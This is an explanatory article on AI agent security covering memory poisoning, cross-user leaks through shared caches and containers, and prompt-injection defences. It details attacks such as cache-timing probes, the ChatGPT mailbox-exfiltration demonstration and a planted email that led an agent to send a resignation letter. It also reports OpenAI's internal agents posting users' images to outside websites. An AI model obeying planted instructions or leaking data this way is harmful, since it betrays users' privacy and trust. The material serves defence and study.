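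Poisoned instructions need to be deleted from memory, but agents don't do this reliably. In the repeated trials by Gadgil and colleagues, Opus 4.7 never followed the private-key rule, yet the rule was still in the file at the end of every sequence. GPT-5.2 removed it every time. In the credit-card test, Opus 4.7 typically warned the user and asked whether to delete the line. This restraint is reasonable because an agent that freely deletes instructions could remove legitimate ones, but the line remains dangerous if the user ignores the warning and later switches to a weaker model.

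Deleting one line from an agent's memory may not be enough if the agent has already copied it into a program, a summary or another memory. A record of where each entry came from and what the agent later made from it would let the user find the copies. Restoring an earlier version of the whole memory is simpler, but it erases everything useful the agent has learned since.

### What an agent loses when it forgets

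People want agents to remember because starting again is tedious. Das and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that can book a whole trip when the user asks for "my usual". If the agent has memory, the buyer doesn't have to explain every week which supplier delivers late, who approves discounts and how she likes her replies written.

Without persistent memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average utility in the tests fell to 18%, compared with 74% to 99% for the four kinds of memory. The tasks were chosen to test memory as well as email, so the loss would be smaller for someone who mostly gives the assistant unrelated, one-off jobs, and a fresh context is an easy choice for those.

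Forgetting can also make an agent less safe. The buyer may have told the assistant in March never to share price notes outside the company. If that instruction disappears along with the supplier's false bank details, there is one less safeguard against the next planted request. Saving everything to disk before compaction doesn't reliably solve this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that no alternative it tested consistently did better than the ordinary summary, even one that kept the full earlier context in a file. A saved rule helps only if the agent rereads it before acting, so the buyer's rule belongs in a short file that she controls and the runtime loads every time.

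## How can one user's data reach another user?

A poisoned memory note affects only the buyer's own account. But her supplier, her competitors and millions of strangers may use the same hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. A fault in the software they share can expose one user's data to another. An agent that works for several colleagues can also use one person's data in a reply to another.

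Sharing a model doesn't in itself expose one user's data to another, because the model's weights stay the same while it answers. One user's text can reach another through the weights only if the provider later trains a model on it.

### What users share

| Shared part | Why users share it | How data could cross |
|---|---|---|
| Serving hardware | Each processor works on many requests at once | The software returns an answer to the wrong session |
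| Cache of processed text | Reusing earlier work saves time and money | A fast response reveals that someone else sent the same text |
| Machines that run code for the agent | Idle machines are expensive | One user's code reads another user's files |
| Internal services | All the agent's code needs the same software packages | One user's code leaves data that another's picks up |
| Connected business systems | Colleagues work on the same records | The agent fetches a record that the person asking may not see |

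Most of these are ordinary software faults. Any online service can mix up two sessions or omit an access check, and engineers can find and patch the error. If data would still leak with a model that never follows a planted instruction and never reveals more than it should, the fault is in the software. The exception is the last row, where the model may receive data that the agent is entitled to read and then repeat it to the wrong person.

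Providers also have to decide whom to separate from whom. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an environment with its own files that is closed off from the rest of the system. Users can also use custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that other people can configure and publish. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, each user had a separate container, but all the custom GPTs that a user used shared it. One custom GPT could therefore read or overwrite files that the user had given to another, until OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

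### The key-value cache

When a model processes a prompt, each of its attention layers computes a key and a value for every token. Both are lists of numbers. The model compares each token with the keys of the tokens up to that point to set their weights, and then adds up their values in proportion. For the token at position *t*, the result is

*o*ₜ = *a*ₜ,₁*v*₁ + *a*ₜ,₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜ,ₜ*v*ₜ

Here *v* stands for the values and *a* for the weights, which add up to 1. The sum stops at *t* because the computation for each token in this kind of model uses only that token and earlier ones. The keys and values of the first 5,000 tokens therefore don't depend on what follows them.

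A provider can store the keys and values for a prompt's first 5,000 tokens in a cache and reuse them for any later prompt that starts with the same tokens. The match must be exact from the beginning, so if the first word differs, the model has to process the whole prompt again.

Agents benefit greatly from this reuse because the runtime sends the whole message list to the model at every step, and most of it hasn't changed since the previous step. Fahey (2026) reports in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI discounts cached input by 90% for its GPT-5 models. In early experiments, reuse made graphics processors 1.5 to 10 times faster at this work.

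A model starts to answer sooner if the cache already holds the opening of the prompt. This can leak information if all customers share one cache, because one customer can send a text and judge from the delay whether someone else sent it recently.

Suppose a competitor has a copy of the buyer's contract and wants to know whether anyone is working on it. A fast response would suggest that someone is, but it wouldn't reveal who. The competitor would also have to reproduce everything that came before the contract in the prompt. In the mailbox assistant, that includes the system prompt, the buyer's request and several emails, so he would be unlikely to succeed. Someone who pastes a contract at the start of a prompt is more exposed.

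### An audit of 17 providers

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 providers shared caches between customers. They ran the tests in September and October 2024 through the providers' APIs, the interfaces that let other programs use a model.

The researchers controlled both the victim and the attacker accounts. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each one token long. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token of the response. For comparison, the researchers also timed new random prompts. Nobody else would have sent the same random letters, so a faster response had to be due to the victim's prompt.

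They collected 250 timings of each kind and computed

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*ₕᵢₜ(*t*) − *F*ₘᵢₛₛ(*t*)]

*F*(*t*) is the share of responses that arrived within *t* seconds, calculated separately for prompts that could use the cache (hit) and for new ones (miss). If 80% of hthe responses to hit prompts and 20% of those to miss prompts arrived within half a second, *D* would be at least 0.6. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they saw would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They first tested a single account, then two users in one organization, and finally two unrelated customers.

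Researchers detected caching at eight providers, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. Anthropic shared its cache only within an organization, as its documentation stated. OpenAI did the same for GPT-4o mini, but all its customers shared a cache for an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search.

The audit could miss caching that didn't affect response times. For example, DeepSeek's own usage figures showed that it cached prompts, separately for each user, but the audit found no sign of this in the response times.

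### How much a fast response reveals

Network delays make individual timings unreliable, but an attacker who flagged only the fastest responses could still find a fair share of the cached prompts with almost no false alarms. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and was no better than guessing for very short ones. Agents' long inputs are therefore easier to detect than a short question to a chatbot.

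But half of the prompts in the audit were ones the victim had sent, whereas a real attacker would mostly guess wrong. Suppose a test flags 50% of cached prompts and 1% of the others. When half of all prompts are cached, 98% of the flags are correct. When only one guess in 100 is cached, that falls to 34%:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

Confirming a guess is also much easier than reading an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover prompts one token at a time, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's guess enters the cache the first time he sends it. The researchers think recovery may be easier when the prompt is a known form with a few private details filled in. Recovering those details would be a serious leak, since many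 business documents are forms of this kind.

### Separate caches and their cost

The remedy is to give each user a separate cache, so nobody can get a fast response from another person's prompt. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

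Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep many of the benefits, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. They didn't measure this, and agent products are an exception because every customer's prompt may open with the same system prompt and tool descriptions.

Suppose this common opening is 10,000 tokens long, 1,000 people use the agent, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. If each person's agent calls the model once, the opening costs as much as about 1 million full-price tokens with a shared cache and 10 million with separate ones. If each agent calls the model 20 times while its cache lasts, the opening costs as much as about 20 million tokens with a shared cache and 29 million with separate ones. Separate caches therefore make the opening about ten times as expensive for a chatbot that answers one question per visit, but only about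 45% more expensive for an agent that works through 20 steps.

A provider could avoid most of the extra cost by sharing only the developer's fixed text and storing everything after it separately. The fixed text contains no private data as long as the user's memory notes come later in the prompt.

Another option is to delay fast responses so that they take as long as slow ones. Gu and colleagues point out that the provider would still save computing time, but users would no longer get faster responses.

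### When many users share one account

Separation by account fails if an intermediary puts all its customers in the same account. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests to many model providers, normally with its own credentials. OpenRouter's customers therefore all look like one organization to a provider.

In November and December 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks for cache sharing between accounts. None of the providers shared a cache between accounts that connected directly. When customers connected through OpenRouter, one customer's prompts were in the cache for another in 100% of tests on Groq, and the timings gave strong evidence of the same on Fireworks. The sharing stopped when customers used OpenRouter with their own provider credentials.

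Fahey concludes that the gateway exposed all three providers' caches, but the evidence for OpenAI is weak. Only 4.8% of OpenAI requests showed a match, far below the paper's 50% threshold, and the timings showed no difference. Still, a match on random text is hard to explain without some sharing. Fahey also warns that attackers could reconstruct prompts token by token, and cites the 2025 audit by Gu and colleagues as showing that this is feasible, although they had tried it and failed.

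Some providers also report how many tokens came from the cache. On Groq, this count revealed the cache sharing when response times didn't, so hiding the time difference wouldn't have been enough to conceal it.

The providers' separation worked as designed, but they had assumed that everyone using one set of credentials could be trusted with the same data. A gateway's customers share its credentials even though they are strangers to each other. Any company that resells access to a model through one account could have the same problem. Fahey proposes that gateways send an identifier for each customer and that providers keep a separate cache for each identifier. Customers can already use their own credentials, but they lose some of the convenience and pricing that attracted them to the gateway. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply to the invitation to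 view it.

### A channel between ChatGPT accounts

The cache reveals at most that someone sent a particular text, but the security company Check Point found a way to move a mailbox's contents from one ChatGPT account to another. Check Point Research's *AI Research* page lists its report, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, under 8 September 2026.

ChatGPT's containers had no direct internet access, and containers from different accounts couldn't contact each other. But all the containers could reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages. As TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains, a container could leave data there, and a container from any other account could read it.

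In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and asked an unrelated question. ChatGPT answered it normally, but in the same turn it picked up a hidden command from the internal service, searched the mailbox and left the results where the attacker's account could collect them. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) reports that the only visible sign was a "Talked to Gmail" label. The label appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late for the user to refuse.

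The attack needed both a software fault and a model that followed planted instructions. Without the shared service, the attacker would have needed another way to get the data out. If no instruction had been planted, two accounts could have exchanged data only if both owners wanted to. Blocking internet access wouldn't have helped, because the data travelled inside OpenAI's own systems.

eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) gives several reasons for caution about the severity. The victim first had to paste a malicious prompt, continue a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT that the attacker had configured. What the attacker could then take depended on which apps the victim had connected. The channel had also stopped working by the time Check Point completed its report. OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned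 the internal service involved.

Check Point demonstrated the theft but reported no real victims, so TechRadar's headline about strangers reading Gmail messages overstates the evidence. The design error still matters, because engineers carefully separated the containers but then connected all of them to a service that accepted and displayed anyone's data. Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have made the same mistake. The remedy is to make such a service read-only for containers, or to separate what they write by user, account and session.

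Users can reduce the damage by disconnecting apps they don't need. ChatGPT also has an "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts.

### A shared link and a long history

In October 2026, the security company Parameter found that a public link to a ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the browser of anyone who opened it while signed in. This flaw didn't involve the model's judgement. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) reports that the code could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server. OpenAI rated the flaw high priority (P1) and fixed it on 26 October.

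Parameter's most stable version required the victim to click a normal preview button. A later version needed only the click on the link, and Parameter reproduced it three times in a separate account.

This was a browser fault of a kind that can occur on any website. Two features of the page, each harmless on its own, together let outside code act as the signed-in user. Separate caches or containers would not have prevented it, because the requests appeared to OpenAI's servers to come from the victim.

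The flaw was dangerous because a chat account can hold years of conversations about contracts, illnesses and arguments with colleagues, and the attacker's code could request them one after another. The size of the context window therefore didn't limit how much the attacker could take. A user who regularly deleted old conversations would have exposed less data, but would also have given up the history that makes the service convenient.

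Users make some conversations public by sharing them. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) examined 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini and found private or sensitive data in 8,131 (8%). A language model classified the conversations, so the exact figure is uncertain. The rate is probably higher in conversations that users don't share.

### The 53 leaked images

User data may also have already left the account that should protect it when something goes wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal training and testing systems had sent data to outside websites. OpenAI identified 53 cases in which the agents posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The links were unlisted, but anyone with a link could view the image.

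The agents had ChatGPT users' images because OpenAI trains models on data from consumers who haven't opted out. It excludes business customers' data unless an administrator agrees to its use. Pandey (2026), in *OpenAI Says AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT User Images Online*, writes that OpenAI removes names, contact details and metadata before training. People familiar with the process told Reuters that some personal information could remain, and removing a name does little to protect someone who is recognizable in a photograph.

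OpenAI had copied these users' images into a collection for training, and an agent with access to that collection and a route to the internet published some of them. No outsider attacked the users, and their accounts worked as intended. Once the copies existed, separating the accounts from each other couldn't prevent this. Opting out of training beforehand would have kept a user's images out of the collection.

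The harm is hard to judge because OpenAI didn't disclose when the agents posted the images or whether real people appeared in them. By late September the hosting sites had removed most of the images, but some were still online. OpenAI said its wider investigation could take months. Mills describes this as the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

### One agent for several people

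In all these cases, the provider meant to keep the users' data separate. A company may instead choose to share one agent among many employees or put it in a group chat where everyone can ask it questions. The agent's context can then hold data that only some of those people are allowed to read.

Developers of personal agents haven't solved this, and most of the attacks across users' accounts that Pirch and colleagues tried succeeded.

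Data can leak between users without an attacker. Black Diamond Consulting's *cross user data leakage* gives the hypothetical example of a patient who asks a healthcare chatbot about her medication. The chatbot answers correctly but adds a detail from someone else's chart. The search that supplied its documents had returned the wrong records, and the model used them as it normally uses any text in its context.

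Suppose the buyer adds her assistant to a chat with the warehouse manager and the supplier's representative. Everyone in the chat can read its replies. A document is safe to use there only if every reader has the right to see it. Write *A* for the people who will see the reply and *R*(*d*) for the people allowed to read document *d*. The rule is

*d* may enter the context only if *A* ⊆ *R*(*d*)

| Document | Who may read it | All three in the chat | Buyer and warehouse manager | Buyer alone |
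|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery schedule | All three | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stock levels | Buyer and warehouse manager | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Price notes | Buyer | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The notes can leak in the group chat no matter who asks about prices. The buyer has the right to see them, but if she asks there, the supplier's representative would also see the answer.

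### Why the check must come first

A company could instead load all three documents and tell the model not to reveal each one to people who aren't allowed to see it. Access would then depend on the model's judgement, which a persuasive message can change. An access check in ordinary code returns the same result however the request is worded.

Checking the reply afterwards isn't reliable either. Suppose that, according to the price notes, the company will pay at most €40 per part, and the supplier's representative asks whether €42 would be acceptable. If the assistant answers that this is slightly too high, it reveals roughly where the limit is without quoting the notes, so a filter that looks for copied text would miss the leak. A more capable filter would have to work out what each reader could infer by combining the reply with what they already know.

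The context also grows as people talk. If the buyer and the warehouse manager have discussed stock levels with the assistant and then invite the supplier, those figures are already in the message list. The assistant then needs a new context containing only material that all three may read. Summarizing the old conversation isn't enough, since the summary could include the same figures.

Companies often give an agent its own account with access to most of their files, so that it can help everyone. If the file system checks only that account's permissions, it will approve a search for the price notes even if the person asking isn't allowed to read them. This is known as the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the runtime should search with the permissions of the person asking and, in a group chat, return only what every member may read.

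The order of steps within the search also matters. If a search tool picks the ten most relevant passages and then removes nine that the user isn't allowed to see, she gets only one, even though the eleventh and twelfth might have answered her question. Filtering by permission before ranking avoids this. The permissions also have to be current, because a search index built in March may still give someone who changed departments in April access to the old team's documents.

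The model provider's cache can also expose one employee's information to another within a company. Gu and colleagues consider the risk slight when coworkers share a cache, but note that a chief executive's prompts may contain information that other employees shouldn't have. They suggest that a company could set up separate organizations with the provider for different groups of staff. The groups would no longer share cached text, so the company would pay more for prompts that the groups have in common.

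These checks make a group assistant less helpful. In the chat with the supplier, it can't use the price notes even to warn the buyer that an offer is too high. It could warn her privately from a separate context, as long as nothing from that context reaches the group unless she shares it.

Access checks also enforce whatever permissions the company has set, including mistaken ones. A salary list in a folder open to all staff may go unnoticed for years because nobody looks there. An agent that searches every folder could find the list the first time someone asks what a colleague earns, and the check would allow the agent to read it.

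## Can models and filters learn to ignore planted instructions in long inputs?

Access checks limit what an agent may read, but the agent can still follow an instruction planted in an email it is allowed to open. Developers also try to train models to ignore planted instructions, or filter the instructions out before the model reads them. These defences often do well in tests with short inputs. Some fail badly in long documents, though it is hard to tell how much of that failure is due to length.

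### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence changes only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several versions, including delimiting and datamarking. With delimiting, the software puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in between. With datamarking, the software repeats a symbol throughout the text, so every sentence in a long document is close to a mark, whereas a delimiter may be thousands of tokens away.

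Marks may work even if the model doesn't understand them. In tests on emails for Google's Gemini, researchers inserted a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, and that email summaries mostly stayed as good. Because the effect depends on how text splits into tokens, the researchers expect the defence to do poorly against attacks in some languages.

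### Ranking instructions by source

A developer can also train the model to give some sources priority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the company's own system message first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally anything a tool returns.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule exactly. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source *i*. Starting with the highest-ranked source,

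*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. If the developer of the buyer's assistant forbids sending price notes outside the company, and the supplier's email contains a request for them, the assistant can't comply with both, so it follows the developer's instruction.

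Read literally, the rule doesn't block a planted instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. If no higher-ranking instruction mentions the price notes, the assistant can answer the supplier's question and send the notes as well. OpenAI does expect its models to ignore malicious instructions in tool results, but a model must first recognize that an instruction is malicious or goes beyond the user's request. A narrow request makes this easier. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users to give agents specific tasks, since a broad one gives hidden content more room to influence the agent.

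To teach GPT-5 Mini the ranking, Guo and colleagues gave it simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while a second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make it fail. The second model tested and revised its messages against the current version of GPT-5 Mini, so the attacks became harder to resist as the defence improved. Ordinary code graded the answers. Some tasks rewarded GPT-5 Mini for granting harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without these tasks, it resisted slightly more attacks, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

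After training, the model resisted 100% of a fixed set of attacks on agents, up from 44%. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from outside OpenAI, the gain was much smaller, from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model and let them revise their attempts. The attackers beat the original model in 36.2% of tasks and the trained one in 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. The 11.7% can't be compared directly with the 100%, because these people attacked the simple training tasks rather than agents with tools, but it does show how much a fixed set of attacks can leave out.

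The training modestly reduced the model's win rate against answers from o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

### Fine-tuning on examples of injection

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, start with ordinary examples that contain an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. They insert an unrelated question into the data. The good answer is the recipe, and the bad answer responds to the inserted question. Training then minimizes

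−log σ(β[*g* − *b*])

Here *g* is the change in the log probability of the good answer since training began, and *b* is the same change for the bad answer. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the gap between *g* and *b* affects the loss. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

A model can reduce this loss by learning the wrong rule. An earlier version of the method, *SecAlign* (2024), always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion parameters then learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model sometimes returned nothing.

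| 70-billion-parameter Llama model | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Inserted instruction always at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
| Inserted instruction at the beginning in about half the examples | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Utility collapsed in the middle row, where the zero appears. Fine-tuning with varied positions made the model more useful and much harder to attack. The defence also adds no delay after training, but the SecAlign researchers don't consider their method a complete solution.

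### Separate detectors

A detector checks the text before the agent acts on it and blocks anything it flags. Some detectors are small models trained to classify text as safe or malicious, while others prompt a full language model to look for planted instructions. Wang and colleagues also describe detectors that measure a model's internal signals, such as whether its attention has shifted from the system prompt to a passage in the untrusted text.

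A detector can miss a real attack. It can also raise a false alarm on harmless text, and then the buyer can't get an answer to an ordinary email.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, caution against directly comparing results for defences that act at different points in a system. A fairer comparison would test the defences on the same documents and against the same attack.

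### Four tasks with long documents

Liu, Jia and colleagues made such a comparison in *LongPIBench* (August 2026). The four tasks in their benchmark are reviewing a research paper, screening a CV, reviewing a code change and summarizing an email thread. Each has 100 synthetic cases and a set of real documents. The inputs run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker wants a high score for the paper, a place on the shortlist, approval of the code or a link in the email summary.

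Liu and colleagues attacked eight models and tested the defences mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They compared their results with those from three benchmarks that use short inputs. The table gives attack success rates. "Find and remove" refers to PromptLocate, a defence that uses a detector and then cuts out the passage that looks planted.

| Benchmark | No defence | Delimiters | Find and remove | Meta-SecAlign 8B |
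|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 67% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 61% | 60% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo | 28% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| LongPIBench | 98% | 96% | 45% | 78% |

The fine-tuned model had seemed almost immune, but it failed in more than three quarters of the long cases. On real CVs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against it, compared with 42% against the undefended model. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Liu and colleagues caution that the larger one may do better.

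Of the nine detectors, two flagged every document, harmless or not, and two missed every attack. The other five were rarely good enough to use. PIShield, which reads internal signals, never raised a false alarm on the synthetic documents and caught 87% of attacks on code reviews, but it caught only 15% in email threads. Attention Tracker caught 79% of the attacks in email threads but also flagged 43% of the harmless threads. If three of 3,000 threads contained a planted instruction, it would catch two or three and raise nearly 1,300 false alarms.

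GPT-5.6, a newer model, was also vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, it did what the attacker wanted in 61% of cases, compared with 8% with no planted instructions. OpenAI measured a much lower rate, 3.77%, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its own attacks on agents.

Liu and colleagues' test setup explains some of this difference. For GPT models, they put the task in the system message and the whole document in the user's message. OpenAI's ranking gives user messages priority over tool results, so the model received a stranger's document as if the user had written it. The 61% figure is relevant to anyone who pastes a document into a prompt this way, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that receives the same document from a tool.

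### Problems with the comparison

Liu and colleagues write that they used the same attack, a combination of several simple tricks, on the short and long benchmarks, but their tables don't support this. All seven figures in the LongPIBench row equal the averages in another of their tables, where they used a different and stronger attack. The planted text in that attack is written as if it came from someone in authority, such as a conference organizer.

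The combined attack succeeded against the undefended Llama model on all of the papers and CVs, but on only 25% of the email threads and 33% of the code changes. That averages about 65%, close to the 67% and 61% on two of the short benchmarks, so much of the apparent jump to 98% comes from the change of attack. The paper has no matching table for the fine-tuned model under the combined attack, so its 78% can't be fairly compared with the short tests.

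Even the 98% is doubtful, because two tables give different success rates for the stronger attack on undefended Llama. One gives 97% for email threads and 94% for code changes, while the other gives 70% and 87%. The higher pair matches the results for a different model, Qwen3-8B, so one set may be in the wrong place.

The tasks and goals also differ. An attacker in AgentDojo needs the agent to take a harmful action, whereas one in LongPIBench usually needs only a favourable verdict. The planted text can also contain false claims about the document's merits, and anyone reviewing a paper or a CV has to consider the claims it makes. A model could therefore ignore every planted instruction and still be influenced by a false claim that the work had won an award.

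### What length does by itself

Liu and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, keeping the model, the attack and the papers the same and varying only how much of each paper they included. The test covered only paper reviews, but the last row of their table repeats the averages for all four tasks. The table below therefore also gives the paper-review figures from their main results.

| Text included | No defence | Find and remove | Meta-SecAlign 8B |
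|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper, as printed for this test | 98% | 45% | 78% |
| Full paper, from the main results | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The trend is the same whichever version of the last row is right. The two defences that worked on short texts became much weaker on longer ones, while the undefended model was already so easy to attack that length could hardly make it worse. Almost all of the fine-tuned model's decline came when the input grew from three parts of a paper to the whole paper. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger input may dilute the defence's signal, or that the positions of the trusted and planted instructions may change their relative influence. Both causes could act together, and the experiment can't separate them.

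*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) compares lengths more cleanly by testing each question in a short and a long form. The researchers started with 694 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer and a planted instruction. A language model then expanded the text around the answer to about 4,900 tokens without giving the answer away. The researchers used the same five kinds of attack on both forms. The table shows average attack success on three open models, first for the short form and then for the long one.

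| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in the data | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
| Warning about malicious content | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
| Text marking | 74.4% → 61.8% | 56.6% → 58.0% | 61.2% → 52.2% |
| User's question repeated after the text | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |

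Without a defence, the longer text did little to make these models easier to misdirect. It changed the attacks' success rate by at most five percentage points, and did not always raise it.

Text length affected the defences differently. The two written warnings helped Llama 3.1 70B considerably in short texts, but in long ones the model did worse with them than with no warning at all. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found a similar reversal when it tested a system prompt as a defence against users' harmful requests and inserted harmless text between the prompt and the request. In Phan and colleagues' tests, neither warning helped Llama 3.2 3B much at either length. On Qwen3 30B, the warning about malicious content cut attack success by about 12 percentage points in short texts and 14 in long ones. Text marking was never more than about a percentage point less effective in long texts than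 in short ones, and repeating the user's question worked better in long texts on all three models. That may be because the repeated question comes right before the answer, however long the document is.

Phan and colleagues tested a detector that had been trained on labelled examples of attacks and removed any text it classified as planted. It also kept attack success at zero in both forms. But when attacks were disguised as a natural turn in a conversation, models using this detector answered only 20% to 26% of the long questions correctly. Detectors don't necessarily miss more attacks as texts grow, but they are of little use if they also delete the evidence a model needs to answer.

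These results fit Liu and colleagues' controlled test better than their headline comparison. Longer inputs weaken certain defences more than they weaken the model itself. But 4,900 tokens is less than 1% of a million-token window, and a full research paper can exceed 10,000 tokens. Phan and colleagues didn't test Meta-SecAlign, so the evidence for its steep decline comes from a single study, and the last row of that study's results is unreliable.

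### Splitting the input into segments

If a planted sentence is hard to find in a long document, a detector could check the document piece by piece. Liu and colleagues tried this and blocked the whole document if the detector flagged any piece. With smaller pieces, the detectors missed fewer attacks but raised many more false alarms. No detector balanced these two errors well at any size the researchers tried.

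False alarms are hard to avoid in long documents. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 50-segment document is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A detector that seems accurate on a single paragraph can therefore block most harmless documents of this length.

Deleting only the flagged segments would do less damage. In the example, the agent would lose an average of one harmless segment instead of the whole document, though that segment could be the delivery clause in the buyer's contract. Only 6 of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed work on segments or smaller units. PromptLocate, which removes a passage and keeps the rest, had the lowest average attack success rate of the preventive defences on LongPIBench's synthetic documents, but it still let through 45% of the attacks.

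### Keeping only what is relevant

Phan and colleagues propose a filter that doesn't try to recognize attacks. Their method, MINE, splits the text into short spans and keeps those that best fit the user's question. It represents the question and each span as a list of numbers that captures their meaning, and then looks for the set of spans *S* with the highest score:

score(*S*) = −½ log(1 − *s*²) − α Var(*S*)

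Here *s* measures how similar the question is to the average of the selected spans. The score rises with *s*, because the first term grows from about 0.14 when *s* is 0.5 to 0.51 when *s* is 0.8. Var(*S*) measures how much the spans differ from one another, and α, set to 0.4, determines how much that variation lowers the score. An advertisement planted in an article about architecture would lower the score by reducing *s* and increasing Var(*S*).

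MINE kept the average success rate of the five fixed attacks below 2% on all three models, in both short and long texts. The share of correct answers fell by only three to four percentage points in the long texts.

This approach suits questions with a definite topic. It suits the buyer's request less well, because she wants to know whatever the supplier has asked, and a planted request for prices could look as relevant as a real one about delivery dates. Phan and colleagues tested this weakness with an attacker who knew how MINE worked and matched the planted text to the document's topic. Length had mattered little under the fixed attacks, but with this attacker, attack success on Llama 3.1 70B rose to 4.8% in short texts and 23.2% in long ones. The model also answered only 65% of questions about long texts correctly, compared with 89% under the fixed attacks.

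### Attackers who adapt

Attackers have beaten many seemingly strong defences by adapting their attacks to them. Tests often fail to reveal these weaknesses because they reuse old attacks. Wang and colleagues note that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed searched automatically for effective text, while researchers still tested defences mainly against handwritten templates.

Attack success can change with the choice of test cases, even without an adaptive attacker. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared a selection of existing agent test cases with newly generated ones. Without an added defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 0% of the existing cases and 45% of the new ones. The new cases differed from the old ones in several ways, so the rise cannot be attributed to any one difference. PromptArmor, a detector that uses a language model, cut the success rate on the new cases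 to 12.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks than it had without the detector. Unlike the failures on LongPIBench, this result shows that at least one detector can reduce successful attacks on an agent without making it less useful.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. This forecast is unproven, but it carries some weight because OpenAI sells a browser agent exposed to these attacks.

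OpenAI has responded by trying to find attacks before criminals do. It trained a model to write planted instructions, try them on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text. In one demonstration, an email planted in the inbox led the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the browser agent against the attacks it had found and released the new version to all users of ChatGPT Atlas.

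### Training as one layer

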